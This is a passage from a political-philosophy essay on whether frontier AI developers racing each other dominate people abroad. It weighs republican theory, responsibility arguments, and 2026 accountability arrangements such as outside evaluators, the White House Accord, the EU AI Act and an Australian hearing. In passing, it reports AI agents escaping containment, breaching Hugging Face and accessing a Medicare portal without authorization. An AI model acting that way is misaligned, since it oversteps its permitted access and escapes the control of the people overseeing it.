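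A government that wants its companies to win, and knowingly lets foreigners bear some of the risk, is harder to classify. It intends the victory but only foresees the risk to foreigners. This case supports Bufacchi's complaint that McKeown's account needs more analysis of both intention and injustice. If foreseeing and accepting a harm counts as intending it, most avoidable injustices that benefit the powerful become deliberate. McKeown probably has to require that the powerful work to keep the injustice in place. By that standard, some conduct in the race could be deliberate injustice, but the race as a whole is not.

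### What the farmer would lose

This verdict still faults the racers, but it leaves out part of the complaint of domination. Suppose a billionaire paid Sandy's rent every month because he felt sorry for her. If he could be relied on to keep paying, she would have a secure home and her deprivation would be over. A republican would still object that she had her home only because he chose to pay for it. The same objection would apply if only the AI companies' good will kept the farmer safe, so calling her dominated does add something. Young would probably agree, since she thought domination was unjust too, but someone who rests the verdict on deprivation alone can't make this objection.

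The larger loss is that nobody in particular has to answer the farmer. She could ask a company that dominated her to justify its power or give it up. But thousands of contributors share the responsibility for reforming a structural injustice, and each has a good deal of freedom to decide how. She can say that they should all do more, but usually not that any one of them owes her a particular step. Guljar reports Serena Parekh's argument that victims of structural injustice often demand accountability as a form of recognition. If the farmer wants the people endangering her to acknowledge her, she may not be satisfied to learn that they are working on the problem with one another.

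McKeown's revision restores part of what the farmer would lose, because it lets her name the powerful agents who could act and haven't. But a company can deserve blame without having to answer to the person it has failed, and Young's model doesn't clearly require the company to answer her.

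## Who must answer to outsiders, and for what

The farmer in Kenya can't impose consequences on an AI company, so even a company that admitted wronging her would decide for itself what to do about it. What it owes her depends on what the wrong is. If the company dominates her, republican theorists think an apology or a safer model isn't enough, and that she must gain some control over its power.

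### What control requires

Pettit (2012), in *Democratic control*, a chapter of *On the People's Terms*, sets out what people need to control their government. Their influence over it must be individualised, unconditioned and efficacious, and must push the government in a direction they find acceptable. Influence is individualised if each person has a share of it, and Pettit thinks this requires that people can contest decisions as well as vote. It is unconditioned if it doesn't depend on the government's willingness to cooperate, and the public can make it so by being ready to resist. It is efficacious if it shapes what the government does, so private lobbies and electoral pressures must not distort it.

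The condition about direction separates control from mere influence. *Theorems and Models in Political Theory* (Ingham 2015) recounts Pettit's example of someone who stands in the middle of a junction waving his hands and influences the traffic by causing chaos. A police officer who does the same controls the traffic, because the drivers go where she directs them. A newspaper scandal about an AI company may be more like the first case, since it can change what the company does without moving it in a direction the farmer has chosen.

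Pettit's conditions are for governments, but a company with uncontrolled power over people raises the same problem. Suppose a developer tried to meet the conditions voluntarily. It might begin with a yearly report on the risks of its models, which would tell the farmer more but give her no influence. If it then surveyed people in fifty countries about how much risk they would accept, and took the answers seriously, those people would have some influence, but the company could ignore the next survey. Finally, it might give a panel of outsiders a veto over training runs. This would be much better, but if the company could dissolve the panel after an unwelcome veto, the farmer would still depend on the company's good will. She would have unconditioned influence only if somebody else could stop the company from dissolving the panel.

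Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, makes a similar point about a well-meaning committee that governs a country. The committee bases every decision on reasons that all citizens recognise as relevant, so they can't complain about what it decides, but they can still complain about its power because nothing forces it to decide this way. A company that consulted the public with complete sincerity would at best be in the same position as the committee.

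Pettit proposes a "tough-luck test" for judging when people have enough control. Suppose a zoning decision reduces the value of your house. If you and everyone else have equal access to a system that really constrains the authorities, you can treat the loss as bad luck, like damage from a hailstorm. If the authorities could have done whatever they liked, you have reason to resent the decision. At present, the farmer couldn't treat an AI accident as tough luck, because someone she has no influence over would have risked her life.

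A share of control over a developer would not give the farmer a veto. Pettit thinks that someone who wants more control over the state than other citizens have is trying to dominate them. If everyone on earth had an equal share of control over the developer, hers would be about one part in eight billion, and most of the others might accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for better medicine. She would then be in as much danger as before, though she might no longer have grounds to complain of domination.

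The farmer might also find the result unacceptable. Ingham argues that Pettit promises policy whose direction everyone is disposed to accept, while his model of democracy guarantees only that policy breaks no norm that everyone accepts. This difference could be large for AI. Everyone may agree that developers must not endanger people needlessly, but they will disagree about whether a 1% risk is needless. The farmer would still gain something important, because she could contest the decision and might get it changed. But republicans seem to need a separate argument about how much risk is too much.

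### Other people's states

Pettit's account of legitimate government covers a state's citizens, by which he means its adult, able-minded and more or less permanent residents. He treats foreigners who live there differently, because they are formally free to leave. That reason doesn't apply to a danger that could reach every country. The farmer can avoid American taxes by staying in Kenya, but the decision she wants a say in could kill her there.

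In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit (2016) extends control to foreigners in two stages. Everyone should belong to a people that controls its own state, and an international order should protect each of these peoples from domination by other states, corporations and agencies. The order would define their "sovereign liberties", the choices that all peoples can make at the same time without wronging one another. These would not include contributing one-sidedly to global dangers such as climate change or the spread of antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Pettit also wants limits on what states may license others to do. If a reckless training run is a danger of the same kind, the United States can't defend it by saying it happens in California. The US government would have to answer to Kenya, and the Kenyan government would have to answer to the farmer.

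By Pettit's test, a people is free from foreign domination if its representatives can talk straight to those of other peoples. Kenya would fail if one of its ministers kept quiet about AI safety for fear that an American company would build its next data centre elsewhere. Pettit expects multinational corporations to exploit governments' desire for investment, and thinks weaker states may have to band together against stronger ones.

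One gap in this arrangement concerns people whose governments don't represent them. Pettit thinks only representative states can validly claim freedom from foreign domination. In *The Domination of States* (2016), Gädeke replies that anyone who dominates a state also dominates its people, whether or not the state represents them. She seems to be right, at least about AI. A farmer living under a dictator would be in the same danger as the farmer in Kenya and would have even less say at home, so it would be perverse if foreign developers owed her less.

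Linger (2017), in *Resisting the Global Leviathan*, describes another gap. Pettit is mainly concerned with foreign power that reaches people through their state, as when one government forces another to change its laws. But if a country closed its borders to everyone with blue eyes, it would control people all over the world without interfering with any particular state. An AI developer can likewise endanger the farmer without pressuring the Kenyan government. Pettit says that the domination of a people matters because of what it does to the individuals in it, so he has no obvious reason to disregard power that reaches those individuals directly.

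Linger also doubts that agreements between states can solve the problem, because states can break them. He wants an independent authority above states and corporations, with individuals able to influence its decisions. Such an authority might protect the farmer better than a treaty would, but it would also be extremely powerful, and she would share control of it with billions of other people. A more modest arrangement would give her two ways to get an answer. Her government could object on her behalf, and if it refused, she could complain to someone with authority over the developer.

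### The people who keep a structure going

If a structure dominates the farmer, control over one developer won't free her. In *Who Should Fight Domination?*, Gädeke warns that people who set out to fight domination may unwillingly reproduce it in the name of justice. She thinks several existing accounts of responsibility don't fully avoid this, including Young's and those based on people's capacity to help. For example, AI companies have the money and expertise to protect outsiders, but putting them in charge of doing so would make outsiders depend on them even more.

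Gädeke assigns dominators, dominated agents and peripheral agents alike a political responsibility to acknowledge their positions in the structure and undermine them instead of simply using them. An AI executive would presumably have to support rules that made outsiders less dependent on how she used her power, even if she already used it kindly. An investor might have to stop treating every safety delay as a sign of bad management.

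Gädeke separates political responsibility for changing a structure from moral responsibility for what a person does within it. An engineer who falsifies a safety test deserves blame, and would even if there were no race. A colleague who does honest work may deserve none, but he still has a political responsibility to help change how the company treats outsiders. Gädeke thinks people who ignore the distinction risk reproducing domination. The honest colleague might do so if he took his clear conscience as a reason to change nothing. Campaigners might do so if they got a reckless executive dismissed and then lost interest, since her successor would have the same power.

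Saying that the farmer shares this responsibility sounds harsh. The best defence is that companies and governments could otherwise design her protection without her, and she would still have no standing in decisions about her own safety. Dominated people also sometimes help sustain the structure that dominates them, as a mother does when she teaches her daughter to defer to men. But the farmer hardly helps sustain hers, since AI companies could ignore her just as easily if she protested every day.

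Her share of the burden should therefore be very small, and it should depend on what she can do without much sacrifice, such as voting for a candidate who takes the matter seriously. Her claim against the developers is no weaker if she does nothing, just as a slave who never rebels hasn't agreed to be a slave. A Kenyan diplomat has more to answer for if he keeps quiet, because representing people like her is his job.

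### If we left, others would take our place

Arms exporters have often excused their sales by saying that the buyer could go to another supplier. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument. In 2014 the Hong Kong police used British-made tear gas against pro-democracy protesters. Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, called this "a rather immaterial point" because the police could have bought the gas from the United States. An AI developer that says its rivals would replace it makes a similar argument about causation, though it may also hope to escape the charge of domination.

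Whether the developer causes harm depends on what would have happened without it. Barry and Øverland, in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, imagine a man, Robinson, living on an island in a lake. Tom and fifty other people shovel garden waste into the lake until the water rises and drowns Robinson. In one version, Robinson would have lived if Tom had added no waste. In another, the other fifty people's waste would have drowned him anyway, and Barry and Øverland call Tom an "overdeterminer" of his death. In the last version, Robinson has already drowned when Tom starts shovelling.

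If its rivals don't react, each of the five developers in the invented example is usually in Tom's first position. Its 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year consists of about a 0.96% chance of being the only one to do so and about a 0.04% chance of being an overdeterminer. So for the excuse to hold, the other developers must not only be dangerous but become more so if this one leaves, as they do in the case where they speed up and the total risk stays at about 4.9%.

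That is a prediction, and a developer that relies on it needs evidence. Christensen describes an official who approves an arms sale without checking the evidence, which suggests that the sale will make no difference. The official still seems to act wrongly, because he didn't check when innocent people's lives were at stake. Christensen also points out that another arms seller may drive down prices, so that a brutal regime can buy more weapons. Another AI developer may likewise make its rivals hurry, in which case its departure would reduce the danger by more than its own share of it.

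Even if the prediction is right, it may not clear the developer completely. A sceptic could argue that Tom does nothing wrong in the second version of the story, because Robinson is no worse off. Barry and Øverland consider this a powerful position, but they think it conflicts with another intuition. If someone could save Robinson only by making other people bear a heavy burden, it seems that he could demand far more from the people with shovels than from a passer-by. That is hard to explain if the people with shovels have no duty to bear any of the burden. Anyone who shares this intuition should also think that governments may make AI developers pay much more than other people to prevent a catastrophe, even if each developer is replaceable.

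The developer's reason for staying may also matter. Christensen discusses Bernard Williams's example of Jim, a traveller who meets a soldier about to murder twenty villagers. The soldier will spare nineteen if Jim kills the other one, and many people think that Jim may do it. In a variation by Victor Tadros, the soldier intends to kill only one villager and will give Jim some jellybeans if Jim kills the villager for him. The villager is no worse off, but it would surely be wrong to accept. A developer that stays in the race because it makes other companies' models safer is a little like Jim in the first case. One that stays for the revenue is closer to Jim in the second, although Jim means to kill someone and the developer hopes that nobody will die. Most companies probably have both motives, so outsiders should look at how much revenue they give up for safety.

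The excuse that a rival would step in is much weaker against the charge of holding uncontrolled power. A slaveholder might truthfully say that somebody else would buy his slave if he sold him, but he is still the slave's master. If a developer that dominates the farmer withdrew and a rival took its place, she would merely have a different dominator.

Pettit's work suggests a better version of the excuse, in which an AI company could argue that it has no acceptable alternative to staying in the race. Pettit thinks an official who would risk her position by refusing to apply a law doesn't apply it voluntarily, so she may not dominate anyone even if her state does. Similarly, he claims that a state doesn't dominate its citizens just by staying in existence, because if it gave up its power, other states would take over its territory and population.

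But a company's staff don't face conquest if it closes. Pettit also distinguishes a state's existence from how it uses its power, and he thinks a state can dominate people through that use even if it can't help existing. Similarly, a developer that couldn't leave the race would still decide how carefully to test its models. The argument from having no choice works better for a junior employee who would lose her job if she refused to start a training run, so outsiders' complaint would be against her employer instead.

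The excuse strengthens the case for seeking a joint halt, because a developer that says it would stop if the others did can hardly oppose an agreement under which they all stop. Each of the five developers might be right that the other four would carry on, but only because the other four reason the same way. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses a similar rationale in an imaginary race to emulate human brains on computers. It argues that if every company acts on its fear of competition, they promote the competition they fear. It also places a special burden on the leading company not to contribute to such a race.

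A developer might reply that it has to stay in the race to have any chance of arranging a halt. Leaving could cut the total risk by about 0.96 percentage points if the others didn't react, whereas a halt by all five would remove the whole 4.90%. Staying would therefore do as much good only if it raised the chance of a complete halt by about 20 percentage points, which is a lot to expect of one company. If the others would speed up to fill its place, leaving would achieve nothing, and even a small increase in the chance of a halt would do more good. But a developer that stays for this reason still exposes the farmer to its own 1% risk. It owes her at least a definite proposal for a halt, with terms and dates, so that she can tell whether it is trying.

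### What each verdict requires

The verdicts lead to different duties, mainly because they identify different wrongs.

| Verdict | Who answers | To whom | For what | What would discharge the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many separate dominators | Each developer or state with dominating power | Everyone subject to its power | Its own uncontrolled power, including the 1% in the example | Giving outsiders control over that power, or giving the power up |
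| A collective dominator | The group, and each member for its part | Everyone subject to the group's power | Its joint power over the total risk of 4.90% | Giving outsiders control over the group's decisions, or ending its ability to act together |
| A dominating structure | Everyone with a position in it, especially the powerful | The people whose objections its norms discount | Helping to keep those norms in place | Norms and institutions that give outsiders standing |
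| Injustice without domination | Everyone who contributes to it, especially the powerful | One another and the public | The insecurity that the race produces | Reforms that make outsiders secure |

Lovett would accept reliable rules as enough in the first two cases, even if outsiders had no control over them.

Outsiders can have security or control without having the other. If all the developers voluntarily became so careful that an accident was practically impossible, outsiders would be secure but would still have no control. If outsiders gained an equal share of control and most of them voted to keep the 1% risk, they would still not be secure.

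Other duties apply under all four verdicts. The allocation in this table is rough because how much each party owes also depends on its power and on what it would have to give up.

| Party | Duties under every verdict | Duties that depend on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Reduce and disclose their own risk, compensate people they harm, and work for common limits | Accept outsiders' control if they dominate them, and answer for the total if they dominate as a group |
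| Host states | Limit the risks they license, and hear foreigners' complaints | Share control over those limits with foreigners if they dominate them |
| Chip suppliers | Refuse to help buyers evade safety rules | Help to change the industry's norms if the structure is dominating or unjust |
| Investors | Avoid rewarding carelessness | Press companies to give outsiders a say if the structure dominates them |
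| Customers | Avoid plainly reckless developers where they reasonably can | Support wider reform if the structure is dominating or unjust |
| Outsiders | None to the racers | Challenge their exclusion, where they can do so cheaply, if the structure dominates them |

Most of the duties in the middle column follow from ordinary morality. People shouldn't carelessly expose others to serious danger, and they should pay for the damage if they do. A developer that sincerely denies dominating anyone might have a fair reason to refuse outsiders a veto over its training runs, but not to hide its risk estimates from them. The duty to hear foreigners' complaints is a little more controversial, but even someone who sees the race as unjust but not as domination needs to find out how it affects the people it endangers.

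Individual customers owe outsiders little. Katz argues that a purchase can contribute causally to a wrong even if the wrong would have occurred without it. But he accepts that the contribution may be too small to explain by itself why the buyer shouldn't make the purchase. A student who pays for a chatbot is hardly answerable to the farmer. A hard-to-replace chip supplier has much more to answer for if it knowingly equips a reckless developer, though it doesn't decide how the developer trains its models.

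### When everyone is responsible

Shared duties are easy to neglect. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for what autonomous AI agents do may become "so diffuse as to lose its bite". Responsibility for the AI race could become just as diffuse, because developers, investors and governments can all blame one another.

When participants in the AI race share responsibility for an outcome, each may still be fully responsible for it. If two people push a man off a bridge, each is fully to blame for his death. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) suggests first identifying the people and organisations that caused an outcome or had a role in preventing it, and then asking which of them are legally liable or morally at fault. One of its examples is Uber's self-driving test car, which killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Scapegoating one person for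 the death could let Uber escape blame, even though the company may also have been at fault for not having adequate safeguards.

This method should work for an AI accident that investigators can trace to a developer. It works less well for the pressure to race, because reducing that pressure is nobody's job. *What is My Role in Changing the System?* offers a partial solution, arguing that people are responsible for structural injustice through their social roles, such as employer, colleague or citizen. A large shareholder can question the directors at a meeting, and a safety engineer can object to a release. If they say nothing, others can name a specific thing they should have done.

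But the engineer would be answering to his colleagues, not to the farmer. To get an answer herself, she needs someone who has to respond first, whatever the others have done. Courts sometimes let an injured person claim her whole loss from any one of the responsible parties, which must then recover the others' shares. If five developers together caused $10 million of damage to a Kenyan bank, the bank could claim all of it from one of them without working out who had done what. If their shares were equal, that developer would then have to pursue the other four for $8 million.

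A host state could play a similar part before any harm occurred. It would answer to foreigners for every large training run it permitted, and demand an explanation from the developer. Pettit thinks a political ideal is only a "metaphysical wish-list" unless it identifies agents who can act on it, and he expects these to be mainly states and organised groups of states. Unlike the farmer, a government can make a developer open its records. But the governments best placed to do this are racing too, so the farmer would be asking one party to her complaint to investigate another. She would therefore also need somewhere else to appeal if it refused.

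## Do the arrangements of 2026 make anyone answer to outsiders?

Suppose the farmer in Kenya had looked in December 2026 for somebody who would answer her. Companies and governments had created several arrangements that year meant to make AI developers more accountable. Four questions help show whether any of them made developers accountable to people like her. Can outsiders get information about what a racer is doing? Can they demand reasons for it? Can they, or someone acting for them, impose a consequence if the reasons are bad? Does the arrangement cover the whole race or only one racer?

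The first three questions come from the idea of accountability, since people can't demand reasons for a decision they haven't heard of. The fourth matters because the total risk depends on all the racers. An arrangement could do well on all four and still fall short of Pettit's standard of control, which also requires that outsiders have an equal share of influence over the decisions.

### Evaluators inside the companies

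Anthropic has done more than OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun receiving employee-level access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval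 to publish.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides whether to grant them any further access they request, and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders have reason to care about those models too, since the breach of Hugging Face happened during a test.

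Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's September pledge of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for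 this kind of evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, which may be true, but outsiders can't hold it to any particular date.

Evaluators can still tell outsiders things that a company hasn't. In November, METR published a study of Anthropic that had begun before the September pledge. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also found that the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic let METR publish these findings even though they were awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

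METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would risk showing other developers how to go faster.

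If he is right, the farmer has some reason to welcome the redactions, because she doesn't want the other developers to go faster either. But then the competition that endangers her also keeps her from examining the evidence about the danger. His argument also only supports hiding the evidence from rivals. An inspector appointed by Kenya or the United Nations and bound to secrecy could read it without speeding anyone up.

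At present the companies choose who inspects them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, already runs a joint business group with the company, and that Anthropic will pay it for the evaluation. METR and Transluce don't take payment for their assessments, which makes them more independent, but it doesn't make them answerable to the people the companies endanger. The farmer can't ask METR to investigate something, and METR's main sanction is bad publicity. Transluce's complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which already oversees the company.

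### A promise made at the White House

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) calls it voluntary, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that it fits on one page. The companies promised four layers of oversight. They would monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure problems were fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord provides for no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

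Much of this was still to come in December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, officials and companies met on December 3 and agreed on a timetable. The companies are to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by that January date.

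Suppose one of these auditors finds that a company can't reliably contain its agents. The auditor tells the board committee, which tells the managers to fix the problem. Fixing it would make everyone safer, but if the managers don't, nothing in the four layers alerts anyone outside the company. The Accord lacks two protections that outsiders have when auditors check a company's accounts. Companies choose and pay those auditors too, and a defender of the Accord could say that this works tolerably well, but the law requires listed companies to publish their accounts and lets shareholders sue if the accounts are false.

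The companies seem to answer to the White House to some extent, since its officials called them in and announced deadlines. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, will also consult public interest groups and religious organisations before reporting on the risks and opportunities of AI, probably around the start of February 2027. Someone may raise foreigners' interests during those consultations. But Trump created the task force to keep America in the lead on AI, so it is poorly suited to hear a Kenyan's complaint that America is racing.

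The Accord covers six companies, which is better than a promise by one, but it doesn't include Chinese developers or limit the pace of anyone's work.

### Laws with penalties

Europeans mostly count as outsiders too, since the leading developers and their host states are elsewhere, but they have the EU's AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, have independent experts test a model, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

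These powers do better on the first three questions than anything the companies have volunteered. The Commission can demand an answer from every developer that sells in Europe. But its powers depend on Europe's market, so a developer that kept a model out of Europe would have much less to fear, however recklessly it had trained the model. Kenya could pass the same law, but a company might leave the Kenyan market rather than obey it. If Kenya acted together with the rest of Africa, a company would have more to lose by leaving.

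The Commission also acts for Europeans. The Act defines the systemic risks of powerful models partly by their impact on the European market. The right to complain directly to the Commission's AI Office about a model belongs to companies that build products on it. The farmer would probably benefit from a precaution the Commission imposed, because developers often sell the same model everywhere. But if the Commission decided that a danger to East African phone networks wasn't its concern, she could do little about it.

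American states can also act on frontier AI, through measures such as Illinois's SB 315. Such measures have an advantage over the Accord because officials can go to court over a breach of a statute. But Illinois officials answer to people in Illinois, and they seem unlikely to spend much of their budget on Kenya.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, said the breach of Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents and answer questions under oath, and some of this may become public. If the court ordered OpenAI to contain its agents better, the farmer would be safer. But Bonta could settle the case without consulting her, in exchange for a payment to California and a promise that satisfied Californians.

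### Talks between the main racers

The US-China dialogue has the widest reach of these arrangements because it includes both main host states. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI after a meeting between Trump and Xi. They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and planned another exchange by November.

A channel like this could save a great many lives. If an American company's agents escaped and attacked Chinese banks, a quick explanation might persuade Beijing that Washington hadn't ordered the attack. But a third country whose banks the same agents had attacked would have no right to hear that explanation, and neither government has promised to publish what they tell each other. Either can also stop talking whenever it likes. So the arrangement that covers most of the race gives outsiders the least. They would benefit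 if the talks led to a joint limit, but they would have no part in setting it.

### The Medicare hearing

Outsiders got one direct answer in 2026, when Australians, who have no vote in the United States, had their elected representatives question an American developer. The breach of Hugging Face had led to admissions of similar incidents, including, according to ITPro, the hacking of an Australian government website. In October, an Australian parliamentary hearing took up an OpenAI agent's access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and obtained an admission from the company.

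It helped that the question was about a particular incident. One company's agent had got into one system, so OpenAI couldn't say that its rivals were responsible or that they would have done the same. Australian law already treats unauthorised access to computers as a crime, so the legislators didn't need a theory of risk or domination. Officials can also check a company's answers against the records that computer systems usually keep of who has used them. A company that hopes to sell to the Australian government also has a reason not to offend the country's parliament.

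None of this would help if the legislators asked about a 1% chance of catastrophe. No Australian computer would have a record of the risk, and OpenAI could reply that nobody knows the true figure, that its own estimate was lower, and that the risk would hardly change if the company stopped.

The hearing therefore does fairly well on information and reasons, but only for this incident. Parliament could embarrass OpenAI and change Australian law, but it couldn't stop a training run in the United States, and it wasn't dealing with the race as a whole. The hearing also required an incident to happen first, and it couldn't have taken place if that incident had been severe enough to destroy parliament.

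One modest improvement would be to use near misses in the same way. If developers had to tell every government whose systems an escaped agent had reached or tried to reach, more parliaments would have a specific incident to ask about. Kenya's parliament might still find it harder than Australia's to get an executive to appear.

### Taking an arms race to court

A government that couldn't get an answer from a racer might try to sue. The closest precedent comes from the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958. On April 24, 2014, the Marshall Islands filed applications against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states. It accused them of failing to negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race and disarm. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires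 its parties to negotiate toward these goals, and the Marshall Islands argued that customary international law placed the same duty on states outside the treaty.

The treaty is a rare case of states in an arms race promising something to outsiders. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, partly in return for the nuclear powers' promise to negotiate. The states that host AI developers have made no comparable bargain with the rest of the world, so the farmer's government would have a weaker case.

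Even with a treaty, six of the Marshall Islands' nine cases at the ICJ never went ahead. The court can hear a case only against a state that accepts its jurisdiction. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had done so in advance, and none of the other six agreed to appear. The Marshall Islands also sued the United States in an American federal court and lost.

On October 5, 2016, the ICJ dismissed the three remaining cases without deciding whether anyone had broken the law. It held that no legal dispute existed when the Marshall Islands filed, because it hadn't been clear to India, Pakistan and Britain that the Marshall Islands opposed their conduct in particular. The judges voted 9–7 for this conclusion in the Indian and Pakistani cases. In the British case they split 8–8, and the court's president, Ronny Abraham, used his casting vote to uphold Britain's objection.

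Two months before filing, the Marshall Islands told a conference in Mexico that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to meet their legal obligations. The majority thought this was too general to count as an accusation against any one of them. James Crawford, one of the dissenting judges, thought the Marshall Islands had taken a side in a disagreement that many states were already having. His view seems more sensible, since Britain must have known that a country exposed to nuclear fallout wanted it to disarm. A complaint about the AI race in general may likewise not count legally as a complaint against any one state, but a government that wants to sue can easily avoid this by first writing to each racing state to say exactly what that state is doing wrong.

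Britain also argued that the court couldn't judge its conduct unless the other nuclear powers took part in the case, a point the court didn't need to decide. Britain relied on a 1954 case in which the ICJ refused to rule on a claim to some gold because it would first have had to judge Albania, which wasn't taking part. Negotiation takes more than one country, so to decide whether Britain had held up disarmament, the court would have to ask what Russia and the United States would have done. Judge Peter Tomka disagreed with the majority about whether a dispute existed, but he accepted a version of this argument.

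This is the AI companies' excuse in the form of a rule about who can be sued. It is strongest against a claim that a state should have reached an agreement, and weaker against a claim that it should have tried to. If China proposed talks on a joint limit and the United States never replied, a court could criticise the United States without working out how the talks would have ended. The rule is weaker still against a complaint about a state's own share of the danger. A court could decide, without hearing from China, whether the United States had licensed a reckless training run. In 1992 the ICJ let Nauru proceed against Australia alone over land ruined by phosphate mining, although Britain and New Zealand had shared responsibility for governing the island.

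In 2017 Britain changed the terms on which it accepts the ICJ's jurisdiction, so that no state can sue it over nuclear disarmament unless the United States, Russia, China and France have also consented and joined the case. Any one of those four can therefore block such a case against Britain by declining to take part.

### When many states contribute

The ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change is more encouraging for outsiders. The court concluded that an injured state can separately invoke the responsibility of each state that has broken its obligations, even though many states contribute to climate change and each could say that its own emissions make little difference. It observed that scientists can work out each state's share of global emissions. States that haven't been specially injured can also demand that the breach stop, but they can't claim compensation for themselves.

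If the same reasoning applied to AI, Kenya could bring a case over an American training run without also bringing one against China. Kenya would still have to show that the United States had broken an obligation. It might rely on the general duty of states not to let activities on their territory seriously harm other countries, but applying that duty to a run that has only created a risk would be new. Risk is also harder to divide up than emissions. Each developer's 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in the five-developer example is known only because the figures are invented.

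The United Nations General Assembly can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion without the consent of the states racing to build AI. It did so on climate change after a campaign led by Vanuatu, a small Pacific state. An advisory opinion isn't binding, and Kenya would still need American consent to sue the United States, but a similar request about AI would at least produce a public statement of what the racing states owe everyone else. Outsiders could quote that statement in later negotiations.

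### Answering to the wrong people

The table compares the arrangements as they stood in December 2026, along with the Marshall Islands' cases.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can learn | Who can demand reasons | Consequence for a bad answer | How much of the race it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Findings, after redactions | The evaluators, within agreed limits | Bad publicity | One company at a time |
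| White House Accord | Nothing guaranteed | Company boards and, informally, the White House | None in law | Six American companies |
| EU AI Act | Whatever the Commission or developers publish | The Commission | Fines and removal from the EU market | Developers that sell in the EU |
| American state action | Whatever officials publish or a court case reveals | State officials and courts | Penalties and court orders | Developers within the state's reach |
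| US–China dialogue | Nothing guaranteed | The two governments | None agreed | Both main host states |
| Australian hearing | Facts about one incident | Australian legislators | Embarrassment, and changes to Australian law | One company |
| Marshall Islands' cases | Little, since the ICJ never considered the merits | The ICJ, if a state accepts its jurisdiction | None | Nine states in the filings, three in court |

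The most common failure is that racers answer to their own governments instead of to outsiders. This is true of American state action and of the Accord, to the extent that the Accord makes anyone answer to a government. In the US–China dialogue, each government speaks for its own side. Europe and Australia are the two partial exceptions. Europe has a market that developers want and Australia had an incident to ask about, while the farmer has neither.

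For some dangers, a government that protects its own citizens from an AI catastrophe comes close to protecting everyone else too. But governments also have to decide how much safety to require, and that depends on whom they count. About one person in twenty-four is American, so if a training run had a 1% chance of killing everyone, about 3.4 million of the roughly 80 million expected deaths would be American. A US government that counted only its own citizens would leave out more than 95% of the harm. It would still count most of the disadvantages of slowing down, because its own companies would lose revenue and its own officials would worry about China. It could do exactly what its voters wanted and still allow runs that it would forbid if it also had to answer to people in other countries.
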